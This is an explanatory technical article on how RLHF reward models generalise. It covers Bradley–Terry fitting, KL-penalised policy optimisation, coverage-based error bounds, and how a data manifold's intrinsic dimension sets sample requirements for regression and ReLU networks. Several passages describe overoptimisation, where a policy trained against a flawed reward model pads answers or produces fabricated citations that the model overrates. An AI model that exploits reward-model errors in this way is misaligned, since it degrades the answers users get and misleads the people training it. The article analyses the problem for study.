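# How reward models generalise beyond their training data, and what the data's intrinsic dimension has to do with it

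## What is a reward model, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of the humans while they train another model. This technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one of several methods now used after a language model's initial training on large bodies of text. Another is training on verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Reward models are used where no such check exists, for instance to judge whether an explanation is clear or a refusal was called for.

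Human judges see only a small sample of the responses that a language model can produce, so a reward model must also be useful for scoring responses that nobody judged. It generalises well if those scores are accurate. Generalisation is harder here than in most of machine learning, because training the language model against the reward model changes which responses the reward model has to score.

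### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers sample responses from it, or from several models, and ask people which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They ask for comparisons because people compare responses more reliably than they score them. A rater may be unsure whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but confident about which of two responses is more accurate (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

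*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the reader should check a recent source. The human judge chose the second answer. The prompt, the two responses and a label for the judge's choice make up one comparison. The label does not record the reason for the choice. The second answer was more up to date, but it was also longer and more cautious, and a reward model has to learn from many such labels which of these differences matter.

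To turn choices into scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is a reward that can take any value, gives

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

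where $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the judge actually made:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer at 1.5 and the Zuma answer at 0.3. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2)$ is about 0.77, so the model assigns a 77% probability to the choice the judge made. The loss is $-\log 0.77$, or about 0.26. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 23% and the loss 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 0.77 in size when the ranking is wrong and 0.23 when it is right, so a wrong ranking also produces a stronger correction. Training lowers the average loss over all $n$ comparisons, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood,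 i.e. finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.5 and 100.3. The difference is still 1.2, so the probability and the loss don't change. Zhao proves that the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons determine only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a score of 1.5 on one prompt and 0.9 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. One recipe that Lambert describes pools the scored responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones for further training, so its selection depends partly on constants that the comparisons don't determine.

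Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small linear "head". The head turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, a long list of numbers, into one score. Liu and colleagues show that if the representation stays fixed, fitting the head is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two such lists. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the representation changes too.

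The formula is a convenient approximation. It treats human values as if they were a single number with logistic noise, so disagreement between judges counts as random error. The theory in later sections still needs a target, the gold reward, which is the reward one actually wants to raise. The learned score is a proxy for it. In experiments, a larger, fixed reward model often replaces the human, so researchers can compute the gold reward.

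### Optimising against the score

Researchers call the model that produces the responses the policy. The simplest way to improve its responses with a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This changes which responses reach the user without changing the policy's parameters. The larger N is, the more strongly the procedure selects for high scores.

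Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Left alone, this process can run off towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

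The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution, which Zhao derives with a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the old one with every response reweighted by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. (Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the constant cancels here too.) Suppose the old policy gives each of the two answers about South Africa half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the score difference of 1.2 shifts the split to 77% and 23%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the difference counts five times as much, and the preferred answer appears 99.8% of the time. The KL divergence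 from the old policy, measured with natural logarithms, is 0.15 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. With two equally likely answers, it cannot exceed 0.69. Instead of choosing $\beta$, one can limit the divergence directly. That limit is the KL budget, K, and a smaller $\beta$ corresponds to a larger budget.

The risk is overoptimisation, the regime in which further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward. Typically, both rewards rise at first, before the gold reward starts to fall. Zhao gives the example of length. If judges often prefer the more detailed of two answers because the terse one left out something important, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a policy trained hard against it will pad its answers until they are less useful than before.

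Lambert does not consider this a failure to generalise. In overfitting, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones from the same task, whereas in overoptimisation the policy does get better at the proxy, but the proxy was never quite the right measure. Zhao describes the same behaviour as a distribution shift, in which optimisation leads to responses whose rewards the comparisons hardly constrain. I think most of the disagreement goes away once we ask where the error came from. If the judges reward flattery, a reward model that reproduced their choices perfectly everywhere would still mislead, and no number of their comparisons would fix it. If their judgements are sound but sparse, the error comes from extrapolating between and beyond them, and more comparisons, or better placed ones, can help. Theorems about sample size concern this second kind of error.

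### What a reward model has to get right

In the weakest sense, a reward model generalises if it is accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source as its training data. To test this, developers set aside some of the labelled pairs, train on the rest, and count how often the model ranks the held-out pairs as the judges did. Classical learning theory covers this case, in which training and test examples come from the same distribution. A model can score well while relying on a shortcut such as response length, because the shortcut works equally well on the held-out pairs.

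It is harder to be accurate on new prompts or new styles of response. A reward model trained on comparisons of cooking advice may have to rank legal explanations, or answers from a newer language model that phrases things differently. Its accuracy then depends heavily on how the developers built the comparisons. Zhao observes that if every rejected response in the data was obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse differences in format or refusal but nothing about subtle differences in truthfulness.

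The hardest requirement is that the reward model be accurate on the responses that optimisation produces. Optimisation selects responses for their high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out that the exponential in the formula above can magnify mild errors wherever the scores are large, so a small average error under the starting policy does not by itself guarantee a good optimised policy.

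Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a number on this. Their bound is

$$\big|\text{average reward error under the optimised policy}\big| \;\le\; C \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the training distribution}}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ measures how far the optimised policy's distribution differs from that of the training data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio between a response's probability under the optimised policy and its probability in the training data, given the prompt. It equals 1 when the two distributions are the same. An invented example shows how a small average error on the training data can become a large one after optimisation. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1% of the training responses contain fabricated citations. The reward model scores these responses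 at 1 when they deserve 0, and scores everything else perfectly. The mean squared error is then 0.01, and only about 2% of held-out comparisons include such a response. If optimisation raises the share of responses with fabricated citations to one half, the average score is too high by 0.5. The coverage coefficient is about 5 and the root mean squared error is 0.1, so the bound is about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the actual error.

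Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses to a given prompt. Unfamiliar prompts and the change in responses caused by optimisation are therefore separate sources of error, and their effects can multiply. However, the bound uses the squared error against the true reward, which cannot be measured directly from comparisons. It also requires that the training source could have produced everything the optimised policy produces; otherwise, $C$ is undefined or infinite and there is no guarantee.

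Zhao defines the reward-model generalisation gap in terms of comparisons instead, as the mismatch between the average preference loss under the policy that generated the training data and under the optimised policy. Written as a difference, with $\ell$ the Bradley–Terry loss from above and $\hat r$ the learned reward, it is

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{optimised}}}\big[\ell(\hat r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{train}}}\big[\ell(\hat r)\big].$$

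Measuring the first term requires fresh human labels on the optimised policy's responses. If optimisation has made all the responses about equally good, judges will split nearly evenly, and even the true reward would have a loss near 0.69, the loss from predicting 50% for every pair. A positive gap may therefore arise partly because the pairs have become harder to tell apart.

### Counting dimensions

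The coverage coefficient multiplies the error the reward model already has on its training distribution. That error depends on the number of comparisons and on how complex the inputs and the reward are. Theory expresses much of this complexity as a dimension, a term that can refer to several different quantities.

A fixed camera takes greyscale photographs, 100 by 100 pixels each, of a mug on a turntable lit by a lamp with a dimmer switch. Each photograph is a list of 10,000 numbers, so the ambient dimension D, the number of coordinates used to write an input, is 10,000. But only the angle of the turntable and the setting of the lamp change between photographs, so the photographs form a curved two-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible pixel lists. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, meaning that it can bend but any small patch of it looks like flat space. The intrinsic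 dimension d is the number of coordinates needed to describe position on a small patch, which here is 2.

Suppose someone judges the photographs only on their average brightness. The reward then depends on a single feature of the image. The number of such features is the preference dimension k, so here k is 1. It can be smaller than d, as it is here, because the judge ignores most of what distinguishes one angle from another. New inputs can differ from old ones in two ways. If the lamp is mostly dim next week, the photographs come from the same surface in different proportions, which is an on-manifold shift. A plain grey rectangle is an off-manifold input because it is not a photograph of the mug, even though it may have exactly the brightness the judge likes.

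The setting of Higuchi and colleagues shows that d and k are independent. Their inputs are Gaussian noise that varies in every direction of the space, so d equals D, but the reward depends on one hidden direction, so k is 1.

For text, D depends on which representation is used. Liu and colleagues list internal representations of 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. For learning, the k that matters is the number of features of the original input that the reward depends on. This can be more than 1 even though a linear head uses only one direction of the internal representation, because training shapes that representation so that one direction is enough.

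| Symbol | Meaning | In the photograph example |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of comparisons (in ordinary regression, of labelled points) | pairs of photographs that the judge has compared |
| D | ambient dimension | 10,000 pixels |
| d | intrinsic dimension | 2: angle and lamp setting |
| k | preference dimension | 1: average brightness |
| s | smoothness of the function to be learned | high if the judge's liking changes gradually with brightness |
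| K | KL budget | how far an image generator may move from its starting output |

A function's smoothness, s (formally, Hölder smoothness), is the number of derivatives it has, with fractions allowed. If its slope stays within fixed limits, s is at least 1, and if the slope also changes at a limited rate, s is at least 2.

Papers use these letters differently. Higuchi and colleagues write d for the ambient dimension, which is D here, so their result that the time to find the hidden direction grows with d is about the ambient dimension. Tang and colleagues use n for the number of prompts used to train the policy and K for the number of responses sampled for each prompt. Every formula from here on uses the table's notation.

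## Why does the dimension of the data decide how many examples are needed?

If we can assume only that similar inputs have similar reward scores, we have to predict a new input's score from labelled inputs close to it. The dimension of the data determines how many of those there are. Statisticians first worked this out for ordinary regression, where each training input comes with a noisy score instead of a comparison.

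### Dividing the space into cells

Suppose each input is a point in a cube whose D coordinates run from 0 to 1. Dividing the cube into cells of width h gives $h^{-D}$ cells. With h = 0.1, that is 100 cells if D is 2 and 10 billion if D is 10. One way to predict a new input's score is to average the labels of the training inputs in the same cell.

This prediction has two sources of error. The first is bias, which arises because the other inputs in the cell are not quite the same as the new one. If the slope of the true function never exceeds L, scores within a cell differ by at most $Lh\sqrt{D}$, so narrower cells mean less bias. The second is variance, the effect of noise in the labels. A cell contains about $nh^D$ training inputs, and averaging that many labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$ leaves a variance of about $\sigma^2/(nh^D)$, so narrower cells mean more variance. Györfi (2013),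 in *Nonparametric Statistics*, proves that

$$\text{mean squared error} \;\le\; c\,\frac{\sigma^2 + M^2}{n h^D} + D L^2 h^2,$$

where M is the largest size of the true score and c depends on D and on the extent of the data. (M appears because some cells may be empty, and the method predicts zero there.)

In a simulated example with 200 points and one coordinate, Györfi gets a squared error of 0.062 with cells of width 0.03, 0.004 with width 0.1, and 0.013 with width 0.5. The narrowest cells fit the noise, and the widest average over too much of the curve.

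Averages exploit only the first derivative of the function. If it has s derivatives, a polynomial of degree below s matches it within a cell to an accuracy of order $h^s$, so one can do better by fitting a polynomial in each cell. Leaving out constants,

$$\text{squared error} \approx h^{2s} + \frac{1}{n h^D}.$$

The first term grows with h and the second shrinks, so the best width, up to a constant, makes them equal. That gives $h^{2s+D} = 1/n$, and therefore

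$$h = n^{-1/(2s+D)}, \qquad \text{squared error} \approx n^{-2s/(2s+D)}.$$

With a million training inputs and s = 2, the best width is 0.1 for D = 2, 0.37 for D = 10 and 0.88 for D = 100. In 100 dimensions, the "nearby" inputs come from almost the whole range of every coordinate, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality.

### Why no method does better in the worst case

Stone (1980), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*, proved that every method, however refined, faces the same limit as the cell method when estimating the function at a single point. The proof compares two functions that are identical except that one has a small bump.

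A bump of width $w$ with $s$ bounded derivatives can have height at most of order $w^s$. About $nw^D$ training inputs fall on it, and each provides evidence of the bump in proportion to the squared height, $w^{2s}$, so the total evidence is of order $nw^{2s+D}$. If $w = n^{-1/(2s+D)}$, this total stays constant however large $n$ becomes, so no method can reliably tell whether the bump is there. A wrong guess gives a squared error of order $w^{2s}$, which is $n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$ again.

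*Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) establishes the same rate for the average error over a region. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof that fills the whole cube with about $w^{-D}$ bumps, each either present or absent, and gives a method too little evidence to decide which for each one. Stone's result also covers the largest error in the region, with $n/\log n$ in place of $n$. The largest error matters for reward models because optimisation selects the responses they overrate most.

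All of this assumes some smoothness. Györfi notes that without any restriction on the function, the error of any method can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, apply the worst-case formula to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images. Each image has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, so D is 150,528. For a root mean squared error of 0.1 with s = 2, and with constants set to 1, the formula requires about $10^{75{,}266}$ images. Yet the best classifier in the 2017 ImageNet competition had the correct label among its five guesses for all but 2.25% of images, so the worst case in 150,528 dimensions describes image classification poorly.

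### Counting only the occupied cells

The derivation above counted every cell in the cube, but many may contain no data. Györfi's proof shows that only the occupied ones matter. Averaged over new inputs, the variance is at most

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \times \text{number of occupied cells}}{n},$$

however unevenly the data fill those cells. A cell with few training inputs gives a noisy average, but few new inputs land in it, and the two effects cancel. (They cancel only if new inputs come from the training distribution, which optimisation changes.)

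In the earlier example of the mug photographs, only the turntable's angle and the lamp's setting vary. Dividing the range of every pixel into ten gives $10^{10{,}000}$ cells, while dividing the range of each of the two settings into ten gives 100 patches of the surface the photographs lie on. The number of pixel-space cells of width $h$ that contain part of this surface grows like $h^{-2}$ as $h$ shrinks, and all the other cells stay empty.

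In general, data on a d-dimensional surface occupy about $h^{-d}$ cells, times a constant that depends on the surface's size and shape. Each occupied cell then holds about $nh^d$ training inputs, and the same balancing gives

$$\text{squared error} \approx h^{2s} + \frac{1}{n h^d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{squared error} \approx n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

The exponent no longer contains D. Halving the squared error requires multiplying n by $2^{(2s+d)/(2s)}$. The table gives this factor for different dimensions and degrees of smoothness. Its last column sets all constants to 1, so it shows only how quickly the required n grows.

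| Dimension d | Factor to halve the error, s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | n for a squared error of 0.01, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 64 | 11 | 4.8 | 10 million |
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 67 million | 12,000 | 10⁵² |

At s = 2, halving the error takes 4 times as much data in 4 dimensions and about 11 times as much in 10, which may be feasible. In 100 dimensions, it takes about 67 million times as much. Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps only if d itself is small, and 100 is too large even though it is far below 150,528.

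The argument also works when the data don't form a perfect surface. Jiao and colleagues describe a more general definition of dimension, the Minkowski dimension, which also applies to jagged sets. It is the rate at which the number of occupied cells grows as the cells shrink. Data may also lie near a surface instead of on it, as long as their distance from it is small compared with the cell width. With d = 2, s = 2 and a million inputs, the best cell width is about 0.1, so deviations of 0.01 hardly matter. With $10^{12}$ inputs, the best cell width would be about 0.01, the same size as the deviations, and the data would no longer look two-dimensional at that scale.

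D can still affect the constant in front of the rate. So can the surface's volume and how sharply it curves, as Jiao and colleagues point out.

### Methods that adapt without knowing the surface

A learning method isn't given the surface the data lie on. Two standard methods from long before deep learning still reach the faster rate without first reconstructing that surface.

Local linear regression fits a plane to the training examples around a new input, giving closer examples more weight, and predicts the plane's height at that input. The bandwidth h sets how far away an example can be and still count. In *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, Bickel and Li (2007) ran this method in all D coordinates, as if the data filled the space. They found a bias of order $h^2$ and a variance of order $1/(nh^d)$, where d is the intrinsic dimension. For functions with more derivatives,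 polynomials of degree s − 1 give the general rate $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$.

The method needs a smooth, invertible map from a small d-dimensional ball to the patch of surface around the new input, with data throughout that patch. The function must have bounded derivatives up to order s. The proof works because, over short distances, straight-line distance is roughly proportional to distance along the surface. If the surface folded back and nearly touched itself, unrelated inputs would fall in the same neighbourhood.

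Bickel and Li tested this on 200 points with three coordinates, all computed from a single hidden number. Their three-coordinate fit did almost as well as one that used the hidden number directly. Adding noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.2, which pushed the points off the curve, had little effect on the error. The test is very small, though, and they say they give no careful minimax argument. The method also needs some knowledge of d, because the best bandwidth, $n^{-1/(2s+d)}$, depends on it. They first estimate d from the data (1.023 in the simulation), then choose among a few bandwidths by cross-validation, i.e. by how well each predicts points left out of the fit.

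Nearest-neighbour regression averages the labels of the m training inputs closest to the new one. (Papers call this number k, but here k is the preference dimension.) A ball of radius r on the surface contains about $nr^d$ training inputs, so the m-th neighbour lies at a distance of about $(m/n)^{1/d}$. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) stresses that the neighbourhood takes on this size automatically, without an estimate of d and even when the data do not form a manifold.

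However, the best m depends on d. For a function with limited slope, the variance is about $1/m$ and the squared bias is about $(m/n)^{2/d}$, so they balance at $m = n^{2/(2+d)}$. With a million inputs, that means 1,000 neighbours if d is 2 but only 10 if d is 10. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, gave a rule for choosing m without knowing d. It raises m until the squared distance to the m-th neighbour exceeds a noise term that falls as $1/m$. The rule needs only the distances and a guess at the noise level, and its squared error is within logarithmic factors of $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, the best possible rate for s = 1.

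Kpotufe requires the function to have limited slope and the data to be locally doubling, meaning that halving the radius of a small ball around the new input reduces the probability inside it by at most a factor of about $2^d$. Because the condition is local, d can differ from place to place. The condition holds for data on several surfaces, and for sparse inputs with at most d nonzero coordinates. But a low local dimension helps only once there are enough data. For example, a long thread wound tightly through a box is one-dimensional, but with so few examples that the nearest neighbours lie on other windings, the data behave as if they filled the box.

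Nearest-neighbour averages cannot exploit more than one derivative, so they cannot achieve the faster rates for s above 1. Some proofs also still depend on D. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) derives the intrinsic-dimension rate for a smooth surface of limited curvature, but only if the number of neighbours, m, exceeds 256 × D multiplied by further logarithmic factors. For photographs of 10,000 pixels, that is more than 2.5 million neighbours, though the true requirement may be much lower. Chen and colleagues prove a rate with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors, for neural networks.

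### One reward is not the worst case

A minimax rate is the best error rate that any method can guarantee over a whole class of functions. For every method and every n, some function in the class causes an error at least that large, but it can be a different function each time. In Stone's proof, the bump gets narrower as n grows, so the difficult function for a thousand examples differs from the one for a million. For a fixed function, the error may fall much faster.

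If the conditions hold, the upper bound covers every function in the class, including the reward we want to learn, but the lower bound shows only that some reward in the class needs at least that many examples. People's preferences were not chosen to be hard to learn, so a high intrinsic dimension alone does not show that a reward model must need an astronomical number of examples.

If the true score is a weighted sum of the D coordinates, ordinary linear regression has a squared error of about $\sigma^2 D/n$, so doubling the data halves the error whatever D is. But Györfi points out that if the function is far from linear, linear regression has a large error at every sample size.

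Rates also hide how quickly the function varies. For s = 1, and for a given noise level and range of scores, Györfi's bound at the best cell width is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{L^d}{n}\right)^{2/(2+d)},$$

with d in place of D for data on a surface. Kpotufe's lower bound contains the same combination. A function that is twice as steep thus needs $2^d$ times as many examples for the same guarantee, which is 1,024 times as many when d is 10. A reward that changes sharply between similar responses, for instance because one wrong digit ruins an otherwise good answer, can be expensive to learn even when d is modest.

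Smoothness counteracts dimension. The exponent depends only on the ratio of the dimension d to the smoothness s, so a function with 50 derivatives in 100 dimensions has the same rate as one with 2 derivatives in 4 dimensions. The constants, however, are very different. A polynomial of degree 49 in 100 variables has roughly $10^{40}$ coefficients, so fitting one in each neighbourhood is infeasible, and high smoothness alone helps more in theory than in practice.

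Structure in the function itself, of which Jiao and colleagues survey several kinds, is more promising. If the reward depends on the input through only k directions, k can replace the input dimension in the rate, even when the data fill the whole space. A reward might also be a sum of parts, say one for accuracy and one for tone. The rate then depends on how many features enter each part and how smooth the parts are, so adding a separate score for politeness requires far fewer additional examples than letting politeness interact with all the other features. Such functions often have no single effective dimension.

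Not every method benefits from such structure. Even if the judge of the mug photographs cares only about brightness, nearest-neighbour regression compares whole photographs, so it looks for a similar angle as well as similar lighting and learns at the two-dimensional rate. To learn at the one-dimensional rate, a method must learn from the labels that the angle doesn't matter.

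## How do neural networks exploit low-dimensional data?

Local regression and nearest neighbours reach the faster rate because they predict from nearby training inputs. A neural network instead uses the same weights for every input, so changing one weight can change its output everywhere. A proof that networks also reach this rate therefore has to show that some network of moderate size can represent the target function on the surface where the data lie, and that fitting a network of that size to noisy labels doesn't take too many examples.

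Chen and colleagues proved both for ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants. Every layer except the last then applies the function ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which replaces negative results with zero. Their theorem assumes that the inputs lie exactly on a smooth d-dimensional surface of finite extent, that the target has more than one derivative, and that each label is the target's value plus independent noise with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

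### A network built like an atlas

Chen and colleagues construct a network that describes the data surface with overlapping flat maps, much as an atlas describes the Earth. Each map, together with its coordinates, is called a chart. The network determines which charts contain the input, computes the input's d coordinates on each of them, evaluates a polynomial in those coordinates, and adds up the results.

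The maximum size of a chart depends on the surface's reach, written τ. The reach is the distance from the surface to the closest point in the surrounding space that has two or more nearest points on the surface. For a circle of radius 3, the closest such point is the centre, so the reach is 3. Two flat sheets 0.2 apart have a reach of 0.1, because every point halfway between them is equally far from both. The reach is therefore small if the surface bends sharply or if separate parts of it come close together, and it is zero if the surface has a crease.

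Chen and colleagues cover the surface with balls of radius r, where r is less than τ/2. Inside such a ball the surface is a single patch, curved gently enough to flatten without tearing or overlapping. They need at most about

$$\text{number of charts} \approx \frac{\text{surface area}}{r^d} \times T_d$$

charts, where $T_d$ is the average number of charts that contain a given point and grows roughly in proportion to d. Halving the reach halves the allowed radius, so it multiplies the number of charts by $2^d$. That is 4 for a two-dimensional surface and 1,024 for a ten-dimensional one.

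The network gets coordinates on a chart by projecting the input onto the plane that touches the surface at the chart's centre. If $c$ is the centre and the $d$ columns of the matrix $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 in that plane, the coordinates are $V^{\top}(x-c)$, which the network then shifts and rescales to lie between 0 and 1. For the mug photographs, this turns 10,000 pixel values into two numbers that identify a photograph locally, as the turntable's angle and the lamp's setting do. The projection is linear, so one layer computes it exactly. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber's similar proof from 2019 uses curved coordinate maps instead. Chen and colleagues point out that those maps need at least $sD/d$ derivatives, or 10,000 for the photographs if $s = 2$.

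The coordinates mean something only if the input lies in that chart. A photograph of the mug from behind might project to the same two numbers as one from the front. The network therefore also computes the squared distance from the input to each centre,

$$\|x-c\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j-c_j)^2,$$

and compares it with $r^2$. A ReLU network cannot square a number exactly because its output is always piecewise linear, but it can come very close with few layers. Three ReLU units make a tent-shaped function,

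$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying g to its own output gives two narrower tents, applying it again gives four, and so on. With $g_k$ for g applied k times,

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{g_k(x)}{4^k},$$

with an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. Five applications bring the error down to 1/4,096, and each further one divides it by four. A network with a single hidden layer would need a separate unit for almost every kink, and the number of kinks doubles each time.

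A further sub-network takes the squared distance and outputs 1 if it is below $r^2-\Delta$ and 0 if it is above $r^2$, with a steep ramp in between.

The network still has to approximate the target function on each chart. Chen and colleagues split the function into pieces $f\rho_i$, where the $\rho_i$ are smooth weights that add up to 1 at every point of the surface and each $\rho_i$ is zero outside chart i. They divide the chart's coordinates into small cubes of width h and use a Taylor polynomial in each cube, which is accurate to order $h^s$. An error of ε therefore requires $h = \varepsilon^{1/s}$, and the number of cubes is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. The network multiplies numbers with the squaring trick, since $ab = \frac14\big((a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\big)$.

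Finally, the network multiplies each chart's polynomial by its switch and adds the products. Near the edge of a chart, a switch can be wrong by as much as 1, but $f\rho_i$ falls to zero at the edge. On the ramp, this product is at most a constant times $\Delta/\big(r(1-r/\tau)\big)$, so a narrow enough ramp makes the resulting error as small as required.

### From network size to sample size

The construction gives a network that is within ε of the target at every point of the surface. With constants left out, it has at most

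$$\log\tfrac1\varepsilon + \log D \ \text{ layers and } \ \varepsilon^{-d/s}\log\tfrac1\varepsilon + D\log\tfrac1\varepsilon + D\log D \ \text{ weights.}$$

The polynomials account for the first term in the number of weights, and the distances account for the other two. Each distance is a sum of D squares, so to keep the total error fixed, the network must compute each square D times as accurately, which takes about log D more layers. The ambient dimension D adds to the size of the network but doesn't appear in the exponent.

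For the photographs with s = 2 and ε = 0.01, and with constants set to 1, the polynomials need about 460 weights and the distances about 138,000. If the photographs did not lie on a two-dimensional surface, the count would be $\varepsilon^{-D/s}$, or $10^{10{,}000}$. Chen and colleagues also cite a 1989 lower bound for any scheme that describes functions by a list of numbers that vary continuously with the function. Such a list needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ entries to cover all functions with s derivatives on a d-dimensional cube. Apart from logarithms, the network is therefore about as small as this kind of scheme allows.

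For the sample size, Chen and colleagues consider the network that fits the training labels best, in squared error, among all networks of a given size. A larger network can approximate the target more closely, but it can also fit more of the noise. They measure the second effect by counting how many distinguishable functions the class contains. If each of W weights can take one of G values, there are at most $G^W$ functions. The effect of the noise grows with the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to W, and shrinks as 1/n. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

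$$\text{squared error} \approx \varepsilon^2 + \frac{\varepsilon^{-d/s}}{n}.$$

The two terms balance at $\varepsilon = n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. The full result is

$$\text{expected squared error} \;\le\; c\,(R^2+\sigma^2)\, n^{-2s/(2s+d)} \log^3 n,$$

where R is the largest size of the target and σ² measures the noise. The exponent is the one from the cell argument, and for a similar reason: the network fits a polynomial in each small cube that contains data.

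The logarithmic factors matter more than they appear to in theorists' notation. With s = 1 and d = 10, the expression $n^{-1/6}\log^3 n$ rises until n is about 66 million. The actual error may well fall long before that, but the bound can't be used to show this.

The constant c is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues say it depends on log D, d, s, the reach, the extent and area of the surface, and the derivatives of the coordinate maps and of the weights $\rho_i$, but they give no formula for how these combine.

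### Rougher surfaces and ordinary networks

Real data need not form a smooth surface. Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the Minkowski dimension, which needs only a count of cells. If N(h) is the number of balls of radius h needed to cover the data, the dimension is the limit of

$$\frac{\log N(h)}{\log(1/h)}$$

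as h shrinks to zero. A smooth surface has its usual dimension under this definition. The Koch snowflake, a jagged curve, needs four times as many balls each time their radius falls to a third, so its dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. With this dimension as d, Nakada and Imaizumi obtain the same exponent as before, up to logarithms.

A jagged set has no tangent planes to project onto, so their network works with small cubes in the original D coordinates. To keep the approximations in neighbouring cubes from interfering, the proof sorts the cubes into $5^D$ groups in which no two cubes touch. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021) show in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* that the network's size and the constant in the error bound therefore both contain a term of order $5^D$. For 10,000 pixels, $5^D$ is about $10^{6{,}990}$. The theorem gives the correct exponent as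 n tends to infinity, but its bound is too large to be informative for any dataset that anyone could collect.

Chen and colleagues' theorem uses sparse networks, in which most weights are exactly zero. Finding the best fit includes choosing which weights are zero, and ordinary training doesn't do this. In *Estimation of a regression function on a manifold*, Kohler, Langer and Reif (2021) prove the same exponent for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer can use every output of the previous layer. The number of layers grows like log n and the width like $n^{d/(2(2s+d))}$. A layer has about width² weights, so the total number of weights is still $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ up to a logarithmic factor.

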